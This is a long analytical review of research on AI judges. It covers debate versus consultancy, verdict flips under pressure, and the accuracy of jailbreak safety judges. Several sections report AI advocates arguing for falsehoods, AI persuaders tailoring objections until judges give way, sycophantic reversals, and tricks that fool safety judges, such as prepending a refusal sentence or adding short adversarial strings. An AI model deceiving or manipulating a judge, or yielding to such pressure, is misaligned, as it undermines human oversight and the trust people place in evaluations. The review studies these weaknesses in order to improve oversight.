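In the third row, the attack success rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong, is 50.7%. Some judges would have changed their minds anyway, since 10.4% ended up wrong even when a correct consultant agreed with their correct first verdict. Subtracting that 10.4% leaves about 40 points as a rough estimate of the effect of arguing for the wrong side.

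The comparison between debate and consultancy has a weakness, because the debate judges were more practised and perhaps more careful. All participants did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the participants for the debates, partly for thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasons. The debate judges' accuracy before hearing any arguments was only about 2 points higher, but they may still have been better at weighing the arguments. The division by the consultant's position doesn't have this problem, because it only compares consultancy sessions with each other.

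Model judges were also more accurate in debate than in consultancy. GPT-4o reached 69.8% in debate, close to the human figure. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 70.7% in debate but scored 19 points lower in consultancy, near the 50% that a judge would score by always accepting the consultant's answer. GPT-4o did best, at 78.5%, when it received a human participant's background and COVID-19 views and the debaters knew them too. By contrast, many models in the study by Carro and colleagues held on to an assigned false belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies' instructions may have differed in how far they overrode what the models already knew.

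### Advocates who choose their own side

The consultants and debaters in these experiments often had to argue for something false, and Rahman and colleagues told the consultant that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. This setup resembles an attack by a deliberate liar and differs from the more common case in which a model gives a wrong answer and then defends it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied that second case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and then argued for its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The gold labels for the 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles came from hidden tests or an exact answer.

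The next table gives the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy, with 95% confidence intervals. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution on its own, among the reviewed cases where its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
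|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) | 67% | 53% |

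In the three pairs that gained from debate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed roughly the same. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues also tried adding a second consultant to defend a separate solution in two pairs, but this didn't provide the same benefit because more advocacy didn't give the judge the independent check it needed.

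Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when shown only the solution. The judge must also check what the critic tells it rather than just summarise it. In the two pairs that debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken. With gpt-oss, the judge seems to have relied on the critic instead of doing its own work.

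A further test supports the first condition. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the first pair to a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters. The gain from adding a critic fell from 0.140 to 0.033, because the stronger judge did much better than the original without a critic and about as well with one. The gain also depends on how the instructions are worded, since simpler instructions for the original judge reduced it to 0.073.

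The researchers caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Even if the critic's advantage over the judge were unrelated to gains from debate, there would be a one in ten chance that it was largest in exactly the three pairs that gained. They also considered other explanations, such as the judge's general ability, and considering several made it more likely that one would match by chance. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two, so the comparison can't show whether one matters more. Both puzzle pairs gained but only one of the three code pairs did, so the type of task may also have contributed.

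In the first pair, the judge did no worse when it also saw a model's defence of its own answer. Its macro-F1 was 0.661 with the solution alone and 0.692 with the defence added, or 0.746 and 0.774 with the simpler instructions. Human judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, lost half of their correct verdicts when a consultant argued for the wrong side. The two studies differ in judges, advocates and subject, so an advocate's being made to argue for a side may not explain the whole difference. Unlike a claim about a virus, a solution to a programming problem also contains most of what a judge needs to check it.

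Forced advocacy can also understate what an attacker could do, because a liar can choose a falsehood that is easy to defend, while an assigned one may be impossible to defend well. Carro and colleagues similarly note that their results describe average falsehoods, not the ones that would mislead a judge most.

### Weighting errors by confidence

An error does more harm if the judge is confident in it, because people or programs are then more likely to act on it. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, propose a measure that takes this into account. One copy of a model explained the right answer to a question in neutral language, another argued emphatically for a common misconception, and a third chose between them. There was no chance to reply. The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chose the false answer.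 The confidence-weighted version is:

confidence-weighted rate = total confidence of the wrong choices ÷ total confidence of all choices

Agarwal and Khanna calculate confidence by multiplying the judge's stated rating, converted from a five-point scale, by the probability it gave to its choice. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge gets 3 of 10 questions wrong, with a confidence of 0.9 each time, and the other 7 right, with a confidence of 0.6 each time. Its ordinary error rate is 30%, but its confidence-weighted error rate is 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 4.2) = 39%. If its confidence in the three wrong choices were 0.3, the weighted rate would be 18%.

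They tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Most had their lowest weighted rates when the arguments were limited to between 90 and 120 words. Both rates count every wrong choice, including those the judge would have made without hearing an argument, so neither isolates the effect of persuasion. The test also always paired a neutral argument for the true side with an emphatic one for the false side, so a judge that distrusted emphatic language would do well without knowing any of the answers.

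### From choices to AUROC

Accuracy in choosing between two statements can differ from AUROC, although both compare true claims with false ones. The two would be equal if the judge scored every statement separately, chose the higher score, and faced pairs matched at random. In the study by Carro and colleagues, both statements in a pair concern the same subject. As with answers pooled from several models, a judge can choose correctly within every pair and still have an AUROC below 1, because AUROC also compares the true statement about one subject with the false one about another.

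Because one of the two statements is supposed to be true, the judge can also reject the false one by recognising the other. Some pairs aren't strict opposites. In one, the US Army is working with the University of Hawaii either on printing living tissue to treat injured soldiers or on printing to speed up the manufacture of equipment. A judge that rates both as plausible could still choose correctly between them, but it could accept the false one if it appeared alone. A website that screens posts usually has only one statement to assess.

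Carro and colleagues report correctness AUROCs, which measure whether a judge is more confident when it is right, from runs in which model judges went on to vote or confer in panels. After the debate but before any discussion among judges, the AUROCs were between 0.83 and 0.89 for judges assigned a true belief and between 0.10 and 0.37 for those assigned a false one. Confidence mostly followed the assigned belief, so judges with a false belief were less confident when they chose correctly.

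Rahman and colleagues' setup is closer to what a truth AUROC requires, because their judges assessed one claim at a time and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Researchers could convert these answers to truth scores and compare the rankings before and after the arguments. Rahman and colleagues instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score gets worse when a judge is too confident, even if the judge ranks the claims well. It improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy.

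When a judge gives only true-or-false verdicts, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. If the human judges were about equally accurate on true and false claims, their AUROC after consultancy was about 0.60 over all sessions, 0.84 with a correct consultant and 0.37 with a wrong one. The 0.60 figure applies when consultants are as likely to argue for the truth as against it, and the 0.37 figure applies when they always argue against it.

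## Challenges to a verdict already given

In consultancy and debate, the judge hears arguments before reaching a verdict. People can also object afterwards, and a judge built on a chatbot can reply and change its verdict. *Jagged Judges*, which Meta published in August 2026, tested nine frontier models with such objections: three from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and two each from the Claude, Grok and Gemini families.

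### Ten turns of objections

The items came from six datasets. In three of them, the judges decided whether a chatbot's response was harmful. In the others, they decided whether a text was toxic, whether a person or a machine had written it, and whether a response to a political prompt hedged and whether it refused the request. The researchers asked for both a yes-or-no verdict and a rating from 1 to 5 on each of these seven questions, making 14 tasks of 100 items each.

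After the judge's first verdict, a simulated user challenged it for up to ten turns. In the mildest challenge, the user only asked whether the judge was sure. In another, the user argued for the opposite verdict, and in a third, the user attributed such an argument to an expert with 15 years of experience. In the strongest scripted challenge, the user presented three arguments from invented reviewers who all disagreed with the judge. The researchers also tried a random mixture of these four.

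In the last test, another language model acted as a persuader. It read the conversation so far and tailored each new objection to the judge's latest reasoning. GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Grok 4.1 Reasoning each took this role in separate conversations.

### Changes without any pressure

Harmless changes, such as repeating the question or adding meaningless characters, altered between 2% and 9% of a judge's verdicts on average. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found similar rates of 3% to 8% when two judges compared the same pairs of answers ten times. *Jagged Judges* is unclear about how it counted repetitions. Its worked example uses the share of repeats that differ from the first verdict, but the notes to one of its tables describe counting any change across ten repeats. The second method would overstate the random variation in a single reply, because ten repeats offer more chances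 for a change than one challenge does.

How consistently a judge repeated its verdicts poorly predicted whether it would keep them under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2% of its verdicts when asked again without pressure, the lowest rate of any judge, but 44% under sustained pressure. After a single scripted challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%, hardly more than it did without a challenge.

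### What the headline figures cover

The abstract of *Jagged Judges* gives flip rates of 25–71% under scripted pressure and 62–91% with a persuader. Elsewhere, the paper reports that judges held about 50% of their verdicts after ten turns with a persuader, which seems to contradict the second range. The next table averages the flip rates over all nine judges, and its last row averages the three persuaders.

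| Pressure | Yes-or-no, turn 1 | Yes-or-no, turn 10 | Five-point, turn 1 | Five-point, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of the four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

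The range of 25–71% matches the results for seven of the 14 tasks, those with yes-or-no answers, after ten turns of one kind of pressure, invented consensus. The judges were steadiest on toxicity (25.1%) and least steady on whether a person or a machine had written a text (70.7%). Across all the tasks and scripted challenges, the lowest average was 2.2%.

Across all 14 tasks, at least one of the three persuaders changed the judge's verdict on 62–91% of items. One appendix defines the figure this way, but another describes it as an average over the persuaders. Only the first definition fits the numbers, because the 14 task figures average 73%, whereas a single persuader changed about 50% of verdicts (the mean of 54.5% and 44.5%). The judges therefore kept about half of their verdicts against one persuader and about a quarter against all three.

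The persuaders' reported flip rates, averaged over the nine judges, were about 65% for GPT-5.4, 51% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 36% for Grok 4.1 Reasoning. If they had succeeded independently, at least one would have changed about 89% of the verdicts. If the weaker two had succeeded only where GPT-5.4 did, the figure would have been 65%. At least one persuader actually changed 73%, which is closer to the lower figure, so they mostly changed verdicts on the same items. An attacker with access to GPT-5.4 would have gained fairly little from adding the other two.

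### Yes-or-no verdicts and ratings

Judges changed yes-or-no verdicts more often than ratings, especially after one challenge. Part of this gap comes from the definition of a flip, which required a rating to move by at least two places, or from the midpoint to either end of the scale. A drop from 4 to 3 didn't count, but it can still put a harmful response below a harmless one and lower AUROC. *Jagged Judges* doesn't report AUROC, although the ratings before and after each challenge would be enough to calculate it.

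The paper concludes that yes-or-no verdicts tend to flip on the first turn or never, while ratings drift gradually. The results for the counterargument and the expert fit this conclusion, since the yes-or-no flip rate had reached about four-fifths of its final level after one turn. The results for mild doubt and the persuader fit less well, since the yes-or-no flip rate nearly doubled in both cases between the first turn and the tenth. Ratings did drift more, and their flip rate against a persuader more than quadrupled.

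Pressure tended to make yes-or-no verdicts stricter mainly on the political tasks, where 86% to 88% of flips were towards the stricter verdict. On the toxicity task and one of the safety tasks, flips were almost evenly divided. The judge's initial verdicts may explain some of this pattern. If a judge initially finds that most responses complied with the request, most of its verdicts can only flip towards "refused". Researchers would need the number of initial verdicts on each side to separate this effect from a real preference for strictness.

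### Borderline and ordinary items

For most datasets, the researchers deliberately chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. To measure how much this raised the flip rates, they repeated one yes-or-no safety task with 100 items drawn randomly from the full dataset. Flip rates under scripted pressure were 5.3 to 12.7 percentage points lower on these items. The largest drop was for invented consensus, from 29.0% to 16.3%.

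The share of items on which at least one persuader succeeded stayed almost the same, at 70.3% compared with 69.7%. Difficult items therefore don't explain why the persuaders did so well on this task. Each persuader's success rate could still have changed, because the combined figure only records whether any of them succeeded. The control also covers just one of the 14 tasks.

Human disagreement gives another indication of difficulty. For the same safety dataset, three people had labelled each item. Under invented consensus, judges flipped 37.0% of their yes-or-no verdicts when the annotators had disagreed and 26.6% when they had been unanimous. Some changes of verdict thus reflect doubtful cases, but judges also gave way on many items that people found clear. (Agreement among the nine judges was an even better predictor of flips than a single judge's consistency.)

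### A challenge that always disagrees

All of Meta's challenges pushed against the judge's first verdict, except mild doubt, which named no alternative. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested whether the results depend on pushing against the first verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, judged which response was better in each of 100 pairs. Human preferences, available for 86 of the pairs, served as gold labels.

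Without a challenge, the judges rarely changed a verdict. They changed 2 of 200 when asked the same question again and none after a neutral request to reconsider. The researchers then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or giving reasons for a particular response.

In the main test, the challenge always favoured the response the judge had rejected. The judges changed 49% of their verdicts overall. When the challenge cited experts, they changed 74%, and their agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%.

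In a second test, the researchers chose which response each challenge would favour without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall and 31.7% after expert challenges. Their agreement with human preferences fell only from 63.7% to 60.5% after expert challenges, and the other two kinds of challenge didn't lower it.

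Challenges that agreed with the judge can't fully explain the smaller effect. The judges chose the favoured response 51.3% of the time without pressure and 49.4% of the time after a challenge. Since 19.4% of verdicts changed but the match rate fell by only about 2 points, roughly 9% of verdicts must have moved towards the favoured response and 11% away from it. The judges therefore changed a verdict about as often when the challenge supported it as when the challenge opposed it.

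This also means that challenges changed only about 18% of the verdicts they opposed, compared with 49% in the main test. Some other difference between the tests, perhaps in the wording, must have contributed. A challenge can change these two judges' verdicts, but the results don't establish how reliably an attacker could steer them to a chosen answer.

The flip rate also depends on when it is measured. Dutta and Moharir also challenged 59 verdicts three times in a row. After the first challenge (doubt), 10.2% of the verdicts differed from the original, compared with 39.0% after the second (experts) and 18.6% after the third (reasons). Of the 59 verdicts, 27 (46%) changed at least once. For the same conversations, a paper could report a flip rate of 19% if it counts only final verdicts, or 46% if it counts any change along the way.

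### When changing a verdict does harm

Dutta and Moharir report that 64% of the changes in the main test were harmful, meaning they moved the verdict away from the human preference. Even so, the judges changed a smaller share of their right verdicts (45%) than of their wrong ones (54%).

Harmful changes were in the majority because most verdicts were right to begin with. Out of 100 verdicts, about 68 were right and 32 wrong. Changing 45% of the right ones gives 30.6 corrupting flips, and changing 54% of the wrong ones gives 17.3 corrective flips. The corrupting share is 30.6 ÷ (30.6 + 17.3), or 64%. In general, for yes-or-no verdicts or choices between two responses:

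corrupting share = a × r ÷ (a × r + (1 − a) × w)

If a judge is equally likely to flip right and wrong verdicts, the share of its flips that turn a right verdict wrong equals its initial accuracy. For this test, that chance baseline is 68%. The observed share was 64%, which indicates that the judges were slightly more likely to flip a wrong verdict than a right one.

Accuracy still fell, because any corrupting share above 50% means that more verdicts got worse than got better:

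change in accuracy = flip rate × (1 − 2 × corrupting share)

With a flip rate of 48% among the labelled pairs, that is a loss of about 13 percentage points in accuracy. A judge that starts at 68% accuracy gains from challenges only if it flips its wrong verdicts at more than twice the rate of its right ones. For a judge that starts at 90%, the rate must be more than nine times as high. A more accurate judge can therefore have a higher corrupting share even if it responds to challenges more sensibly.

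The expert challenges fit the same pattern. If the 74% flip rate also held for the labelled pairs, the drop in accuracy from 67% to 48% implies that the judges flipped about 70% of their right verdicts and just over 80% of their wrong ones. Flipping 74% of verdicts at random would have lowered their accuracy to about 42%.

Whether a challenge raises or lowers accuracy depends partly on how many of the original answers were right. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then objected with another model's answer. They chose the cases so that about half of the original answers were right. When the objection included full reasoning, the models gave up 45.2% of their right answers and 66.4% of their wrong ones. About 40% of the changes were therefore from right to wrong, and accuracy rose by roughly 11 points. If 68% of the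 original answers had been right, the same rates would have made 59% of the changes go from right to wrong, and accuracy would have fallen by about 9 points.

Stating what the answer should be, without any reasoning, changed 84.5% of the models' answers, compared with 56.1% when the full reasoning was given. It changed 75.7% of the right answers and 92.9% of the wrong ones, so the models distinguished less between right and wrong answers than they did when given the full reasoning.

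A test's design can also determine which verdicts can flip. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested judges that choose between two responses by adding misleading cues. The odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high for right verdicts as for wrong ones. The paper attributes this largely to the design, because most cues favoured the worse response or counted against the better one, and so could only overturn a right verdict.

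### The baseline for Meta's results

In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure went from correct to incorrect, as did 70% of those with a persuader. The paper concludes that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, consistently outweighs accurate reassessment. Testing that explanation requires the judges' initial accuracy, which the paper doesn't report. The 60% figure in an appendix comes from a worked example with five invented items.

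The flip rates only narrow the judge's initial accuracy to a wide range. If a persuader changes about half of all verdicts, and 70% of those changes are from right to wrong, then about 35% of all verdicts started right and became wrong, and about 15% started wrong and became right. Initial accuracy must then have been between about 35% and 85%.

That range allows very different explanations. If the judges were initially right 60% of the time, scripted pressure would have changed right and wrong verdicts about equally often, and the persuaders would have overturned right verdicts about 1.6 times as often as wrong ones. If the judges were initially right 70% of the time, scripted pressure would have been more likely to change wrong verdicts, and the persuaders would have changed verdicts whether they were right or wrong. Only in the second case would the judges have shown some ability to recognise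 their mistakes.

The effect on accuracy is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the starting point. On the five datasets with gold labels, ten turns of invented consensus changed about 41% of verdicts. If 56% to 63% of those changes were from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by roughly 5 to 11 points. If a persuader changed 50% of verdicts, and 70% of those changes were from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by about 20 points. These estimates are approximate because they combine different tasks and count changes of rating as changes of verdict.

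The researchers also tested 60 combinations of dataset, answer format and pressure separately. Corrective flips were significantly more common than corrupting ones in only three. The paper states that challenges lowered accuracy in the other 57, but a combination with no significant corrective effect may also be neutral. The pooled figures are better evidence than this count that pressure usually does harm.

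### What counts as the right verdict

What counts as a correct verdict differs across these studies. Dutta and Moharir's gold labels are human preferences, so a judge that changes its choice between two good responses may not have made a factual mistake. Their judges changed their verdicts 75% of the time on pairs where the two judges had initially disagreed and 43% of the time where they had agreed, so many of the changes probably involved close comparisons.

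The safety and toxicity labels in *Jagged Judges* depend on a policy. For example, the toxicity instructions count flattering stereotypes about a group as potentially harmful, which a reasonable person could dispute. The judges were generally least steady on whether a person or a machine wrote a text, the one question that doesn't depend on anyone's standards. But they had to infer the author from style, so they had little to rely on when someone objected. A judge that can check a claim against a document or a calculation might be steadier, though neither study tested this.

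### Whether judges face such challenges

Most judges in use today probably never receive an objection, because they return their verdict to a program that only records it. *Jagged Judges* acknowledges this and suggests that the tests of harmless changes are the most relevant for such systems. An attacker can still add similar pressure to the judge's input, such as the false note about an expert review in the experiments by Brown and colleagues. But the judge has not yet given a verdict at that point, so the flip rates measured in conversations may not apply.

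In scientific peer review, authors routinely reply to their reviewers with objections. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested two language-model referees on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that the referees gave way to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. *ReviewerToo* (2025) also found that AI reviewers performed worse after rebuttals.

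Human reviewers change their scores too, though *Jagged Judges* doesn't include a human comparison. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025 in which 75–81% of scores stayed the same after a rebuttal, 17–23% rose and about 1% fell. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that clarifications backed by evidence were most strongly associated with higher scores, while vague or defensive replies had little effect. These figures aren't a direct baseline for the judges, because real authors often supply new information and nobody knows which of the final scores were right.

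Automated moderation could create similar conditions if users can appeal to the judge that removed their posts. The harm would then depend on who appeals. Suppose a judge removes 100 posts, 90 of them correctly, and reverses 30% of challenged removals, whether or not the removals were correct. If everyone appeals, it restores 27 posts that break the rules and 3 that don't. If all 10 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only 10 of the others do, it restores 3 of each. The harm should therefore be measured against the judge's accuracy on contested decisions, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy.

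An operator could also present an appeal in a neutral format, showing the judge its original answer and the opposing one side by side. Kim and Khashabi compared this format with objections raised in a conversation. Seven of the eight models accepted the opposing answer less often in the neutral format. On average, they gave up 31% of their right answers instead of 45%, and 56% of their wrong ones instead of 66%. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in both formats, about 12 points in the neutral one and 11 in a conversation, because half of the original answers were wrong. The same rates would lower the accuracy of a judge that starts at 90% by about 22 points in the neutral format and 34 in a conversation.

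## Judging the outputs of attacked models

A jailbreak attacks the target model, and the judge sees only a request and the resulting response. It assesses the claim "this response is harmful", with harmful responses as the positive class. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 paper that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that judges do this "only slightly better than a random coin-flip". If that is right, many published attack success rates give very little information about how often the attacks on target models worked.

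### How the audit worked

The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the 400 in the test set of HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B.

The attacks differ in how much they use a judge. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores as feedback to search for a successful prompt. Best-of-N (BoN) draws up to 10,000 responses per request and keeps the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful. The paper describes the other three, GCG, PAIR and sending the unmodified request, as working without judge feedback. That grouping is loose, because the paper's description of PAIR mentions feedback from a safety judge, and the researchers also drew multiple responses to the unmodified requests.

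Human labellers saw each response with the original request and rated it from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and obtained another 4,272 labels through Labelbox, a data-labelling company. They reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

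Of the 6,642 labelled responses, 1,437 (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless. The paper's text swaps these two percentages. For the main comparison, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and target model, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

They tested four specialised safety judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench judge, a version of Llama 2 13B trained to recognise harmful behaviour.

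### Results by attack and target model

On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. The ROC curves mostly stayed close to the diagonal, so a different threshold wouldn't have helped much.

The effect of an attack depended on the target model. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Llama-3.1-8B's responses to these requests were among its hardest to judge. On average, responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from larger models.

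Some of this variation is probably chance. The 20 combinations of attack and model average 137 responses each in the balanced set. With that many, the standard error is about 0.05 for an AUROC near 0.5 and about 4 percentage points for an accuracy near 50%. An AUROC of 0.48 is therefore no evidence that JailJudge ranked responses in the wrong order. The gap between 45% and 58% is about twice its standard error, but that pair was picked as an example from many possible ones.

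Other experiments show how the attack and target model could together affect a judge's accuracy. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), judges sorted responses to attacks into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. One attack put requests in the past tense, which made harmful answers resemble historical overviews. According to the study's reference judge, this attack produced 30% of the compliant responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 49% of those from Gemma-3-12B. A small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, recognised harmful compliance in only 3 of these 45 responses from Qwen and none of the 63 from Gemma. A judge that fails to recognise harm in one style will therefore miss more of it from a target model that is more vulnerable to attacks producing that style.

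Style can mislead a judge even when the harmful content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge*, a 2025 study of safety judges, found that changes to a response, such as to its style, could shift a judge's error rate by up to 0.24. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) added only a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses that judges had correctly flagged. Three small general-purpose models changed their verdict to "not harmful" on 39% to 88% of these responses, but the HarmBench judge did so on only 0.4%. A target model that apologises and then complies could cause the same error without anyone intending to fool the judge. The HarmBench judge was much more vulnerable to an attacker with access to its internal parameters, who could overturn 21 of 30 correct verdicts by adding a short string of text.

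### What labelling only flagged responses does

The coin-flip result, like every accuracy and AUROC in the paper, has a weakness, because the four judges were tested only on responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. The researchers ran StrongREJECT on all the responses before any person labelled them, and kept only those it scored above 0.5 for harmfulness. They did this to save money, since most attack attempts fail and people would have spent most of their time labelling obvious refusals.

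Suppose a target model produces 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. A filter with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 180 harmful responses and 80 harmless ones, and people label only those 260. A judge that makes exactly the same errors as the filter has a balanced accuracy of 0.9 on all 1,000 responses. Its balanced accuracy on the 260 labelled responses is only 0.5, because it classifies them all as harmful and so is wrong about every harmless one.

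The result depends on how many errors the judge and the filter share. All four judges in the next table have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% on the full 1,000 responses.

| Errors in common with the filter | Harmful responses caught, out of 180 | Harmless responses flagged, out of 80 | Balanced accuracy on flagged responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only as many as chance would produce | 162 | 8 | 0.90 |
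| Half of the misses and half of the false alarms | 170 | 40 | 0.72 |
| All | 180 | 80 | 0.50 |
| All of the false alarms but none of the misses | 160 | 80 | 0.44 |

An accuracy below 50% on the flagged responses, such as the HarmBench judge's 45%, can therefore come from either a judge that is right nine times out of ten on unfiltered responses or one that is guessing.

The filter can also lower AUROC, because it removes the easy comparisons. For example, a judge might always score plain refusals below harmful responses but only be able to guess on other harmless responses. If 90% of the harmless responses are plain refusals, its AUROC on all responses is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the filter removes only the refusals, the AUROC drops to 0.5.

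Safety judges seem to make many of the same mistakes. When the other three judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were all wrong about a response, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. Three of the four judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on such responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap on a different set of human labels. Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability, confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe. LlamaGuard-3 missed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 expected if the two judges' errors were independent. Neither result measures the overlap with StrongREJECT directly, but both make a large overlap plausible.

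The filter may also explain the paper's finding that responses didn't become more harmful as attacks progressed. People rated only the flagged responses from each stage. If an attack raised the share of harmful responses from 1% to 50%, but the flagged ones were equally harmful throughout, the ratings would stay flat. According to the paper's appendix, the filter probably removed many refusals from the early stages.

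The audit does support the narrower conclusion that an operator who used one of these four judges to check the responses StrongREJECT flagged could not remove many false alarms without also losing genuine cases. This matters in practice because adding a second judge is an obvious way to check the first.

### Judges on unfiltered responses

Other studies have compared judges with human labels on more than just flagged responses. Gao ran the HarmBench judge on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested the same judge on 400 responses from five attacks on four target models. Mu also tested judges on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, which excluded refusals but hadn't been filtered by a judge.

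Two further studies included both flagged and unflagged responses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI on attacks against frontier models, checked its automatic evaluators against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts. Of these, 400 were balanced between flagged and unflagged. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used 100 responses that its judge, GPT-4o-mini, had flagged and 100 that it had passed.

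| Study | Judge | Responses | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | HarmBench judge | 596, unfiltered | 90.1% |
| Mu | HarmBench judge | 400, refusals included | 88.3% |
| Mu | JailbreakBench's instructions, run on a 27-billion-parameter model | 330, refusals excluded | 85.5% |
| Timm and colleagues | FAR.AI's evaluators | 600, mostly balanced by verdict | 89.0% |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | GPT-4o-mini | 200, balanced by verdict | 93% |

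The first row contrasts most directly with the coin-flip audit, because the HarmBench judge is also one of the four judges in that audit. Its precision of 0.835 and true-positive rate of 0.974 imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.91. The comparison may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the 596 responses come from the collection that HarmBench's creators used to validate it and so may resemble its training data. Many of the 400 responses in Mu's test come from old target models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

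Mu's second set is useful because it leaves out refusals, the easiest harmless responses to judge. JailbreakBench's instructions were among the weaker methods in that study, and only 22% of the responses were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have been right 78% of the time. But the published precision and F1 imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.82, well above guessing, so judges don't necessarily fall to chance when refusals are left out. The coin-flip result probably also reflects the choice of responses that had fooled StrongREJECT, and perhaps the particular target models and attacks.

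None of these studies used the responses from the coin-flip audit, so they can't show how its four judges would have done without the filter. Someone could find out by labelling a random sample of the responses that StrongREJECT passed and giving those labels more weight to represent all the passed responses. Later work has more often repeated the audit's conclusion than tested it. *The Great Pretender* (2026), for example, cites the coin-flip figure as an established result, then studies random variation in attacks and judges.

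### Harm that judges miss

An audit that labels only the responses the filter flagged can find false alarms but not the harmful responses the filter missed, so it will tend to suggest that attack success rates are overestimated.

Tests that include passed responses often find the opposite. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors were harmful responses that it passed, and one was a false alarm. If people had labelled only the 100 flagged responses, the judge would have appeared 99% accurate. The paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates, but the size of the underestimate depends on how many responses the judge passes. If the judge flags 5% of a model's responses, and 99% of the flagged responses and 13% of the passed ones are harmful, the true harm rate is 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.13, or about 17%.

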